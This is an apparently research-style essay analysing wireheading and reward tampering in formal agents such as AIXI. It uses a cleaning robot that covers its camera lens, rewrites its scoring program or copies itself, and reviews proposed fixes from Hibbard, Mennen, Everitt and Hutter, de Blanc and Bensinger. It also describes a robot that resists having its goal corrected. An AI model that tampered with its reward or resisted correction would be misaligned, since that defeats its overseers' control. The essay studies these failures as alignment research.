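Hibbard arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. He could not see them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged them reasonably happy. Since he was not observing them, he was evaluating his mental model of them. Watching a film on television would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

His model-based utility functions work in two steps. The agent first finds the program q₀ that best explains its history h, balancing the fit against the program's length. It then scores the internal states of that program:

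$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where z is a possible sequence of internal states. The percepts help to determine which z is likely, and the score belongs to z.

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three on-off variables that follow a repeating pattern, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its output matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it leaves its observations alone, because without real data it would lose track of the pattern after a break and its guesses about the hidden variable would get worse. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see, and it scores an average of 0.875 per step if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it blinds itself. Hibbard offers these examples as demonstrations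 and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard also notes an exception for deterministic worlds. An agent that has learned such a world completely no longer needs to observe it, so its objective gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate. A robot that could predict every footprint could mop just as well with its lens covered. It would gain nothing from the photograph either, so it would be indifferent between the two. If some events are random, even a robot that knows all the right probabilities needs a working camera to find out which events happened.

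The same change can be made to AIXI. In *universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong author, Anja, proposed replacing its rewards with a utility function over entire histories of actions and observations. Alex Mennen replied in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see. It could penalise actions that look like wireheading, but the agent would exploit any it failed to penalise.

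Mennen's own proposal moves the utility function inside the sum over programs. For a given course of action, AIXI adds up the rewards that each program q would output and weights them by the program's length ℓ(q). Mennen keeps the programs and weights and replaces the rewards:

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k + \dots + r_m) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q,\, a_{1:m})$$

Both sums run over the programs that fit the agent's history. The utility U depends on the program that the world is running on and on the agent's actions from step 1 to step m. Together, these determine everything that happens, including events that no sensor registers. The new agent makes the same predictions as AIXI and is equally dualist, because its actions still enter every program from outside.

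The proposal needs utility to be bounded, or the sum may not converge. An agent with an unlimited lifetime may also have no best plan. Mennen imagines an agent that gets 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button at step n, and nothing if it never presses. Waiting another step always looks slightly better, so the agent waits for ever and gets 0. This can't happen if utility is continuous, meaning that plans that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* later proved that an optimal policy exists for a version of AIXI with any continuous utility function, though that version scores histories of actions and percepts, as Anja's does.

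Whether Mennen's agent wireheads depends on U, so his claim that it is in no danger of wireheading is too strong. A program and a sequence of actions also determine every reward the agent receives, so U could add up those rewards, which would make the agent AIXI again. Everitt and Hutter construct a similar case, a utility function over states of the world whose value is whatever the agent's sensor reports in that state. An agent with this function formally has a goal about the world, but it wireheads like any reward seeker. Utility functions that take the world model as input allow world-directed goals, but the designers still have to choose one.

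### Reward as evidence

Designers of a cleaning robot may not be able to write down a utility function over states of the world. Rewards are easier to give, so one compromise is to have the agent treat rewards as evidence of what the designers value, and then pursue that.

Unlike the realistic agent, such an agent can't always judge plans by its current utility function. Another LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone's current utility function rates two places equally, so it sees no benefit in a plan that would get the sandwich to the right one. It has to judge the plan by the utility function it will have afterwards. The post acknowledges that this looks risky, but argues that it doesn't permit wireheading in the traditional sense, because the utility function changes through an abstract calculation rather than a physical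 process.

Everitt and Hutter found that physical tampering with the evidence is enough. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent has a set of candidate utility functions u, and the value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

B contains the agent's predictions of states and rewards, as before. C(u | s, r) is the probability that u is the true utility function, given that the agent received reward r in state s. Suppose the agent treats every reward as an accurate measure of the state's utility. After receiving r, it eliminates every candidate that assigns s a utility other than r. The average utility of s across the remaining candidates is therefore r, and the formula reduces to the reward seeker's.

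In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also set its sensor to report any reward. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and sets the sensor to 1, it will later take that reading as evidence that losing is worth +1, so the plan scores 1. The agent correctly predicts how each plan would change its beliefs, and it chooses this one because it leads to the beliefs that are easiest to satisfy.

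The remedy is a constraint on actions. For each state that an action might lead to, the agent compares the rewards it predicts with the rewards it would expect if they honestly reported utility, given what it now believes about utility. It may take the action only if the two distributions match. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, the predicted probability of a reward of 1 is 1, whereas honest reporting would give 1/3. The constraint forbids the plan. For the actions that remain, the value becomes

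$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

which contains no reward at all. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards when they arrive, but it can't plan to receive a particular lesson. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should.

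In a toy simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a reward seeker always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states in which the sensor was accurate.

Designers don't need to list the forbidden actions, because a mismatch between the two distributions reveals them. But an agent that failed to predict what the tampered sensor would report might find no mismatch, so the safeguard works only if the agent predicts well. The theory also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two distributions to agree whenever the sensor hasn't been tampered with. How to ensure this in general is an open problem.

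Everitt and colleagues describe two related designs for agents that receive information from a user over time. The first uses this information to infer the reward function the user intended. In the grid with the user, it goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. The second works out what the user would have told it if it had followed a safe, fixed policy, and pursues that. Neither gains by altering the user's answer to make it more convenient. Both may still want more information than people want to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

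### The robot with a goal about the floor

Now let the cleaning robot keep its perfectly accurate model, and let its objective be the share of the floor that is clean at each step, whatever the camera shows. Suppose that the floor averages 0.2 when nobody mops. The robot predicts the following, with a discount of 0.9:

| Plan | Reward per step | Clean floor per step | Total by reward | Total by floor |
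|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean for ever | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cover the lens for ever | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |

A reward seeker and a floor cleaner would fill in the middle two columns identically and differ only in which one they add up. The floor cleaner also predicts the perfect rewards, but it doesn't count them.

The robot can still touch its equipment under the new objective. If bleach were about to splash the lens, the robot might briefly cover it to be able to see the floor later. The robot also incurs no penalty if it rewrites its scoring program and then goes back to mopping. If the rewrite took no time or other resources, the robot would be indifferent to it. Normally it would take some time that the robot could have spent on the floor. Everitt and Hutter rely on a similar point when they assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper won't do so.

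The office doesn't need a manager to watch the robot, either, because the floor cleaner's total for covering the lens is 2 whether or not anybody is looking. The reward seeker, by contrast, cleaned only while somebody might catch it.

The two robots share every belief about the floor, the photograph and themselves, but only one of them wireheads. This is the strongest evidence that an agent's objective determines whether it wireheads.

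### Finding the floor in a learned model

A robot with a goal about the floor can pursue it only as well as it can predict the state of the floor. A reward seeker needs to predict only one number, its reward, but the floor cleaner needs a model that keeps track of the dirt while the photograph hides it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of a world model, which has to cover the hidden state of the world, how observations arise from that state, and the effects of actions. If the robot's model did not separate the floor from the picture of the floor, it might predict that taping up the photograph cleans the office. The robot would then cover its lens because it believed this would clean the floor. Better knowledge would correct that mistake, but it would not stop the reward seeker from covering its lens.

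A world-directed goal therefore needs an accurate model, but somebody also has to connect the words "clean floor" to the right part of that model. The parts of a learned model don't come labelled. Hibbard proposed giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions or pictures, to match to structures in its model after learning it. His example is a utility of 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both the man and his health. He accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification may also match several things. The task is harder still for Mennen's U, which has to identify a clean floor in every program that could be running the world, however that program represents floors.

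Some present-day planners do specify goals with pictures. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) analyses systems that turn each image x into a compact code f(x) and learn to predict how the code will change. To set a goal, the designer supplies an image x_g. The planner then looks for actions that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{z}_T - f(x_g) \rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the predicted final code and the code of the goal image. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) likewise scores a plan by its predicted final code, with the goal encoded in the same space.

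Neither paper is about tampering, but the formula could lead the cleaning robot to prefer it to mopping. Suppose the goal image, x_g, shows a clean floor and the robot can tape a print of that image over its lens. The final camera image will then be almost identical to x_g, and the two images will have almost identical codes. A planner that predicts this correctly will find a distance close to zero for taping and a larger one for mopping, which leaves the chairs and shadows slightly out of place. A worse predictor might not have foreseen that taping would work. Although the goal is represented in a learned model, it is still a goal about the camera image. To distinguish a clean floor from a taped print, the code would have to depend on more than the current image, for example on the robot's memory of having taped something to its lens.

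Researchers are studying when a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem for recovering a causal model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. The hidden variables in the recovered model may differ from the ones people use. Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. When these conditions fail, a robot could predict every image as well as its designers do but have no variable that corresponds to their idea of a clean floor. An agent's goal can also stop referring to anything when the agent replaces its model with a better one.

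The robot's behaviour alone doesn't show what its goal refers to. *Math for AI safety* notes that many combinations of a world model and a goal fit the same behaviour, so inferring both requires further assumptions.

The same ambiguity affects an agent that learns its goal from rewards. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function that returns the sensor's report always fits the observed reward, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. Their constraint doesn't protect against tampering if the agent becomes certain of that function, because the rewards it predicts from a tampered sensor then match the ones it expects. They suggest that such functions might have too low a prior probability to do harm.

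Ordinary mistakes in the reward signal could convince the robot that its designers value the reward number, even if it first thought this unlikely. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent confident that they value a clean floor and 1 per cent confident that they value the number. Glare from a window then makes the scoring program output 0.6 when 90 per cent of the floor is clean. The robot has an accurate world model, so it knows how clean the floor is. If it assumes that rewards are always accurate, the 0.6 rules out the hypothesis that its designers value a clean floor, leaving only the one about the number. A robot with a poorer model might have concluded that the floor was dirty and kept the right goal.

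Designers can reduce this problem by telling the robot that rewards are sometimes wrong, but they must then describe those errors correctly. If they leave out glare, every sunny day gives the robot more evidence that its goal is the reward number. Once the robot has settled on that goal, valuing futures realistically makes the problem worse, because the robot will resist anyone who tries to change its goal back to the floor.

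## Whether goals about one's own inputs rest on a mistaken picture of the self

The cleaning robot in these examples knows that it is a machine in an office, and the version that collects reward covers its lens anyway. According to the counter-argument, it is unnatural for an agent to know this and still care about its own inputs, since an agent cares about them only because it or its makers picture the agent as standing outside the world and receiving reports about it.

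This argument draws on two posts Bensinger published in 2014, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* and its sequel, the dialogue about AIXI. In a shorter version of the dialogue, Bensinger says that the character who criticises AIXI also speaks for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

### Three symptoms

The posts describe three symptoms in AIXI. The first is immortalism, which causes the anvil problem because AIXI does not foresee that its percepts could end. The second is preference solipsism, which means having final values that concern only one's own states, as a reward maximiser does. The third is a failure to improve itself. AIXI could work out that a certain computer relays signals between it and the world, but it would treat that computer as a tool. It would not infer that damage to the computer could change how it thinks, or that an upgrade could make it think better.

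Bensinger traces all three to AIXI's dualism. AIXI looks for the simplest program that could be feeding its sensors. It therefore treats the world as a "qualia factory", a machine for producing experiences, and tries only to predict the next one. An agent that understood its own position would look for the simplest lawful universe in which something like itself would happen to receive this data. Bensinger thinks an agent needs to see itself as part of the world before it can work on improving it.

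Immortalism and the failure to self-improve are gaps in what AIXI can predict, whereas preference solipsism concerns what it values. The posts suggest several ways that preference solipsism could be connected to the self-model. Designers who think of the agent as sealed off from the world may give it goals about whatever crosses that boundary. The agent's hypotheses may be unable to express the goals that people would rather give it. Or the agent may want its inputs because it misunderstands what it is, and would stop wanting them if it learned the truth. Better self-knowledge could correct this in an existing agent only in the last case.

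### The goals that designers write

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it. A designer who relies on this diagram has little to define a goal with besides actions and percepts. AIXI's equation has symbols for actions, percepts, and the programs that connect them, but none for objects in the environment, such as a floor.

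That is plausible as part of the history of AIXI, but designers have also had reasons for choosing reward that do not involve a picture of the self. Hutter writes, in a 2005 passage quoted by Bensinger, that the designers of a generally useful machine usually don't know its goal or its environment in advance. A reward number lets somebody supply the goal later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* mentions another influence, the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a received number captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. This hypothesis is about goals, and someone who believes that minds are entirely physical can accept it.

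*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a further reason to define an agent's goals in terms of its percepts. An agent may replace its whole picture of the world as it learns, and a goal about atoms is no longer well defined if the new picture has no atoms. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same, so a goal about percepts remains well defined. De Blanc still finds reward unsatisfactory, because it is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want, and the agent may manipulate it.

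Drawing a boundary between agent and environment doesn't force a designer to write a percept-based goal. Mennen kept AIXI's boundary but wrote a utility function about the environment beyond it. An engineer can also give a real robot a percept-based goal, by wiring in a reward sensor, while knowing that the robot is made of parts.

If the designers' habits are to blame, the mistake happens before the agent exists. Teaching designers to think of agents as physical might lead them to write better goals, but a finished reward seeker that learned the same lesson would still pursue reward, since its objective is already defined as the sum of its rewards.

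### What a dualistic agent cannot want

Bensinger's dialogue argues that an agent with a larger hypothesis space can prefer a wider range of scenarios. In the comments, Bensinger gives a world that does not contain AIXI as an example of a scenario outside AIXI's range. All of the hypotheses of a dualistic agent like AIXI are about its own inputs and their possible causes, so it cannot directly represent a world without itself. If that is right, it could not have goals about such a world.

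The agent's own death is the obvious test, and AIXI does better on it than the anvil story suggests. Some of its programs stop producing percepts, because they run for ever without printing anything more. The probabilities that AIXI's mixture ν gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall after a history h and an action a,

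$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha),$$

as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.1. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without any explicit representation of it. In one of their examples, an agent can walk safely or jump off a cliff. AIXI always walks, and it can go on believing that jumping would kill it, because nothing it experiences while walking counts against this.

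*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* lets designers assign a utility to a history that stops. They could give an early end a very low utility, or a high one if the agent has finished its job. A dualistic agent can therefore have goals about whether its inputs end.

It is less clear that the end of the inputs means death. The paper reports no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and proposes that it could instead represent ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The interpretation affects what the agent does. In the "perilous" environment, the risky policy was worth 2/3, because it might end everything, and the safe policy was worth 1. If the agent instead treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst possible rewards, it assumes a reward of 1 at every later step, since the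 only possible rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. This adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, bringing it to 4/3, so the agent now takes the risk.

Bensinger has two replies to the suggestion that AIXI can represent its death by a program that halts. One is that AIXI would never find such a program likely, because a shorter program, without the instruction to halt, would reproduce all of AIXI's past percepts and carry on. He compares AIXI to somebody who has had a series of strange accidents with a toaster and is asked how likely the next attempt to make toast is to end the universe. This objection is about AIXI's predictions, so it doesn't apply to an agent with the true probabilities. Martin and colleagues' informed agent has the same dualistic form as AIXI, and it avoids certain death as long as its rewards are not negative.

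His other reply is that a halting program describes the end of everything, whereas an agent's death leaves the rest of the world in place. A commenter, Cyan, answered that although AIXI predicts its inputs, its hypotheses are programs that can model a whole universe, including one without the agent in it. Cyan seems to be right, because a program could print its last percept when the anvil lands on the robot and then keep simulating the office for years.

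Whether the agent can care about those years depends on what its utility function takes as input. Suppose the anvil destroys the robot, and then either a caretaker mops the office or a burst pipe floods it. The robot's history of actions and percepts is the same in both cases, so any utility function over histories must score them equally. Mennen's kind of utility function can depend on the program itself, so it can score the mopped office higher. Both agents are dualists, so the limitation comes from scoring histories, not from dualism. Another commenter, jimrandomh, similarly argued that the designers have "already lost" if a utility function covers only a sensory channel, whereas an agent whose utility function covers a world model can find itself in that model.

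A dualist agent still can't have some goals. None of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses contains AIXI itself, and standard AIXI doesn't predict its own actions, though a variant that Wyeth and Hutter study does. Bensinger describes AIXI as able to consider every way the world might be, but not every way AIXI might be located in it. It can have the goal of keeping the computer in room 4 running, but not of keeping itself running or its own values unchanged, because none of its hypotheses identifies that computer as AIXI. Designers can often work around this by defining the goal in terms of particular hardware. One commenter suggested multiplying the agent's utility by zero if a particular computer stops, and expected the agent to behave as if it were terrified of death without understanding the concept.

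Being unable to want some things doesn't make an agent want reward. A dualistic robot can express the goal "the floor is clean" even if it cannot express "I keep running". A larger hypothesis space would give designers more goals to choose from, but the sum of rewards would still be among them. Bensinger is therefore right that agents with a larger hypothesis space *can* prefer more scenarios, but this gives no reason to expect that they will.

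### Learning that one is physical

The most ambitious form of the counter-argument is that an agent wants rewards because it takes itself to be a spectator, and would lose interest in them if it learned that its sensors, memory and planner are objects like any other. Bensinger doesn't assert this, and *Solomonoff Cartesianism* suggests the opposite about AIXI, warning that a more knowledgeable agent may find more creative ways to seize its reward channel. The argument still needs an answer, because if it worked, an accurate self-model would prevent wireheading.

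Suppose the cleaning robot heads for the socket by the window because it believes the socket is live. If it learns that the socket is dead, it loses its desire to get there and stops trying. That desire was derived from a desire for a charged battery and a belief that the socket would charge it.

A final desire isn't derived from anything else, so it doesn't depend on a belief in this way. Learning improves the probabilities P in the agent's equation but leaves the objective U as it was. For learning to change U as well, the agent would need a further rule,

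$$U_{\text{new}} = F(U_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}),$$

which takes the old objective and the new beliefs and returns a new objective. The ordinary reward maximiser has no such rule. When it learns that its reward is a voltage in a memory cell, it has learned a fact about the thing it is maximising.

A designer could add a rule, such as one telling the agent to stop valuing anything that turns out to be part of itself. This might work, but only because the designer had decided in advance how the discovery should change the agent's goals. The robot would not adopt the rule on its own, because its model predicts that doing so would reduce its reward. In a footnote, Bensinger mentions Daniel Dewey's proposal for value learning, in which an agent gradually learns which outcomes to pursue. That agent can change its goals in response to evidence because its design includes something like F from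 the start.

Some tampering does come from a desire derived from another goal, and a better self-model helps in those cases. In a comment, Bensinger imagined a dualistic agent that wants real paperclips. It might edit its camera feed to show paperclips because it thinks it is editing the world.

Dualists can also learn a lot about their bodies without changing their goals. Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on AIXI's embeddedness, reported in a comment on the dialogue that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent that writes on paper can see the hand holding the pen, and it will form a model of nearly all its hardware by watching itself act. A reward seeker that learned about itself this way would know where its reward number came from, and so where to interfere with it.

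### What "my input" refers to

A better argument that self-knowledge undermines percept-based goals is that even a final desire, which doesn't depend on beliefs in the way that derived ones do, can lose its object. A child who wants above all to please Father Christmas has a problem on learning that Father Christmas doesn't exist, even if the desire was final. Perhaps a desire about "my input" also loses its object once the agent understands that it is a physical system.

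AIXI's inputs are defined exactly. Under a fixed rule, what the agent senses at each step is whatever the environment program has just printed. Bensinger calls this rule a bridge axiom because it connects the agent's experience with its model of the world and no evidence can revise it. He wants to replace it with bridge hypotheses, which would let an agent consider different possibilities for which physical events are its experiences.

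An agent that can ask what its reward is will find several candidates. The cleaning robot's reward could be a property of the light reaching its image sensor, the number that leaves the scoring program, the voltage in the memory cell that stores the number, or a variable in the planner that reads the cell. If somebody runs a second copy of the planner on another machine, the reward could be the number there as well. In the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, Yudkowsky raised the related problem of how an agent with no predetermined boundary around its senses should connect a new sensor to its existing picture of the world. He thought an agent might be able to choose to treat arbitrary events in its memory as observations.

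While the equipment works normally, all these candidates rise and fall together, so the old goal never had to distinguish between them. Tampering separates them:

| What "my reward" refers to | Photograph over the lens | New scoring program that always outputs 1 | Writing 1 into the memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score that the original program would give the camera image | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
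| The number that leaves the scoring program | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| The number in the memory cell | Counts | Counts | Counts |

So the phrase "maximise my reward" does not determine what the robot should do, even if the robot can predict every voltage accurately. Two robots could agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about which of them is the reward. If the goal also covers copies, the robot has a reason to build more, since a second planner with its own memory cell fixed at 1 would raise the robot's total from 10 to 20.

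But the photograph satisfies the goal in every row, so covering the lens is a good plan even if the robot doesn't know which part of its equipment it cares about. A goal with several possible meanings still guides action when the same action satisfies all of them.

For the robot to go back to mopping, one of the candidates has to lie outside it. There is one available, since the chain of causes that ends in the memory cell starts at the floor. Suppose the robot gives a weight w to the possibility that its reward always meant the cleanliness of the floor, splits the rest among the candidates in the table, and scores each plan by the weighted average. Cleaning for ever is worth 7 whichever meaning is right. Covering the lens is worth 10 if the reward is inside the robot and 2 if it is the floor, so its average is

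$$10(1-w) + 2w = 10 - 8w.$$

The robot prefers to clean only if w is more than 3/8. Nothing in its predictions determines w.

Experiments would probably mislead the robot about what its reward is. If it wrote a 1 into the memory cell while the scoring program output 0, it would find the 1 in its record of past rewards. If "my reward" means whatever best predicts the next entry in that record, such evidence favours the candidates closest to the planner, and the floor is the furthest away. *Solomonoff Cartesianism* describes computable variants of AIXI discovering their reward circuits through this kind of test.

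The designers can also remove the ambiguity by stipulating a definition. A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that an agent could have a pre-processor that converts all sensory data into a fixed format, and asked why such an agent would need to do without a boundary. If the robot's code defines its reward as the content of a particular memory address, the goal is well defined again. The robot can know that the address is a piece of silicon and still maximise the number stored there.

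### Ontological crises

An agent that changes its picture of the world may need to work out what its old goal means in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum picture in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has no obvious way to score the states in that picture against its goal.

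His proposal is to translate the new states into the old ones. Suppose the agent has replaced an old model O₀ with a new model O₁. A map φ gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state s′ that might correspond to it. The old utility function then yields a new one:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s').$$

The map must depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the sensors will show. He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability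 distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five positions. De Blanc's program searched for good maps from ten random starting points. In the best result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the new middle position corresponds about equally to the two old inner positions. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

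The same method can translate a reward seeker's goal when the agent learns that it is physical. Suppose its old model has two states, "reward 1" and "reward 0", and it values the first. Its new model has four, because the floor may be clean or dirty and the memory cell may contain 1 or 0. When the floor is dirty and the cell contains 1, the new model predicts a reward of 1, so this state has to map to "reward 1". Mapping it to "reward 0" would make the divergence infinite, because the old model would then rule out the percept that the new model predicts. The translated goal therefore values a 1 in the cell whether the floor is clean or dirty. The agent now has a physically accurate picture of itself, and its goal still leads to wireheading.

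This happens because the method preserves the distinctions in the old goal, which were only between rewards. The same property helps an agent that cared about the floor from the start, because its old model has separate states for clean and dirty floors that states in the new model can match. A method that made the reward seeker care about the floor would have to add information that was in neither the agent's old goal nor its predictions, such as what the designers meant the reward to measure.

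De Blanc's method assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves the case where they are replaced to others. His remark that percept-based goals avoid ontological crises relies on the same assumption. If somebody gives the robot a new camera with a different format, or the robot has to work out which events in its memory are percepts, the set of possible percept sequences is no longer fixed. The counter-argument is therefore partly right, because a percept-based goal is immune to ontological crises only if something fixes the agent's boundary.

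But goals about the world face the same difficulty, often in a worse form. De Blanc's own examples are goals about a temperature and a position. "Clean floor" also gets harder to interpret as the robot learns more physics, because it will have to decide whether the underside of a loose tile counts and how many molecules of soap make a stain. If the robot lost every goal that lacked a single physical meaning, it would lose the goal of cleaning the floor along with the goal of collecting reward, and would have no goals left to send it back to work.

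Moreover, an ontological crisis happens to an agent while it is learning. An agent whose world model has been perfectly accurate from the start never changes that model. If its objective ranks the futures in the model, somebody has already decided what the objective refers to.

### Concessions and replies

Bensinger's claims are more modest than the argument others might build on them. *Solomonoff Cartesianism* states, "Not all wireheaders are Cartesians, nor do all Cartesians wirehead." A footnote cites Mennen's agent as an example of a dualist with preferences about its environment, and Bensinger expects wireheading to be more tractable for such an agent. He adds that an agent can be bad at preserving itself, or uninterested in modifying itself, without being a dualist. These symptoms therefore suggest dualism but can have other causes.

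Bensinger also separates two problems that are both called wireheading. Larry Niven's science fiction popularized the word, with characters who become addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain. Bensinger calls this irrational wireheading, because the addicts lack self-control and lose sight of more complex goals they would like to pursue. AIXI would be a rational wireheader, since seizing the reward channel achieves everything it values. He suggests calling the human problem "pleasure addiction" and AIXI's "preference solipsism". An addict may have reason to regret the habit, but a rational wireheader has no other goals that would make it regret wireheading, so better self-knowledge would give it no reason to stop.

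People can be rational wireheaders too, or at least say they want to be. In a discussion of Bensinger's posts, one commenter said they wanted to wirehead and asked why anyone would consider this irrational or corrupt. Another doubted that the wish was genuine and proposed an experiment in which doctors would connect an electrode to the first commenter's pleasure centre for a set period, disconnect it, wait until any dependence had worn off, and then ask again. Still wanting the electrode at that point would show a real preference rather than an addiction. Neither commenter suggested that the answer would depend on whether the person believed in an immaterial soul.

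Bensinger posted anonymous replies from three AIXI specialists. One agreed that AIXI might learn to hack its reward signal, "like humans doing drugs", and that from AIXI's point of view nothing would be wrong with this, at least if it did not soon lead to the robot's destruction. The specialist thought the same was true of any agent, and that the important question was whether the people who control the reward could keep AIXI doing what they wanted. The specialist thought they could at first, as adults do with children, by punishing dangerous experiments early and sometimes by deceiving it. Because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, this might be easier than raising a teenager, but it would be very hard to keep up for long.

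The specialist also denied that dualism prevents AIXI from coping with changes to its body. If somebody rewired the robot after step 718 so that the command for the left arm moved the right one, AIXI would treat this as an environment in which the command has a different effect from then on. Its hypotheses already include such an environment as long as a program can compute the change. The specialist added that no agent, human or otherwise, fully understands its own workings.

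A LessWrong commenter called V_V argued that the symptoms have different causes and that only self-modification might have something to do with dualism. Anyone who learns by trial and error can make a permanent error, such as dropping an anvil on their own head, and an agent needs prior knowledge to avoid this whether or not it can represent itself. V_V considered wireheading a general problem of reinforcement learning. People who don't believe in souls do something similar when they use contraceptives, which let them enjoy the reward that evolution attached to reproduction without reproducing, or when they game the measures by which society rewards them.

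A sketch in the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism* supports this division, although the commenter who wrote it was explaining how to avoid all the symptoms at once. The agent in the sketch searches its models of the universe for everything that depends on its own decisions, so it would notice that an anvil was about to destroy something it acts through. The commenter credits a separate feature, built-in preferences instead of a reward channel, with preventing preference solipsism. If the two symptoms had a single cause, one of these features should have been enough to prevent both.

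Bensinger replied to V_V that people avoid death by generalising from the deaths of others, and that human wireheading is the irrational kind. He then said that dualists could only partly solve the wireheading problem, because their hypotheses leave out some good and bad states of affairs. He defends the claim that dualists cannot express certain goals, but not the claim that an agent would stop valuing its inputs if it knew what it was.

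V_V is closer to the truth in blaming reinforcement learning for wireheading, but that category is both too broad and too narrow. It includes agents that learn from rewards by treating them as evidence about the world, and these agents may have no wish to maximise their rewards. It also leaves out Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, which uses the delusion box although it has no reward signal.

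## Formal agents whose dualism has been repaired

If AIXI pursues reward only because it models itself as outside the world, a similar agent with a better self-model should pursue something else. Theorists have designed several such agents. Some predict their own actions, some can represent a world that contains machines like themselves, and a few have no fixed boundary between themselves and the world. Each design includes a goal, so we can check whether the goal changed along with the self-model.

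### Joint AIXI

AIXI predicts its percepts but has no theory of where its actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter removed this difference in a variant called joint AIXI. It treats its whole life as one string of alternating actions and percepts, and predicts every symbol of the string x with the same mixture:

$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

Each ν_i is a hypothesis about entire strings, actions included, and w_i is its starting weight. To choose an action a after a history h, the agent needs the probability of each percept e that might follow. It gets this by conditioning:

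$$\xi^U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

The weights on hypotheses now depend on the action, which they don't in AIXI. Suppose two hypotheses about the office are equally likely. Under one, the robot mops at 90 per cent of steps and the manager is generous with batteries. Under the other, it mops at 10 per cent of steps and he is stingy. When the robot evaluates mopping, the first hypothesis gets a weight of 0.9, so the robot expects more batteries if it mops, even though mopping doesn't make the manager generous. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, as opposed to causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about.

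Putting actions and percepts into one mixture can keep an agent from learning a simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter test the agent in an environment that echoes its actions. The agent outputs 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives its own output as its reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because the echo is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly. But for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct echo keeps dropping below a fixed level under 1, so its probability for the whole run of correct echoes falls to zero.

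No computer program could generate this sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter suppose that an adversary chooses it, because joint AIXI's own choices are also uncomputable and so none of its hypotheses describes them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

A partial repair is to normalise the mixture by dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The probability of the correct percept then approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments with chance events, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

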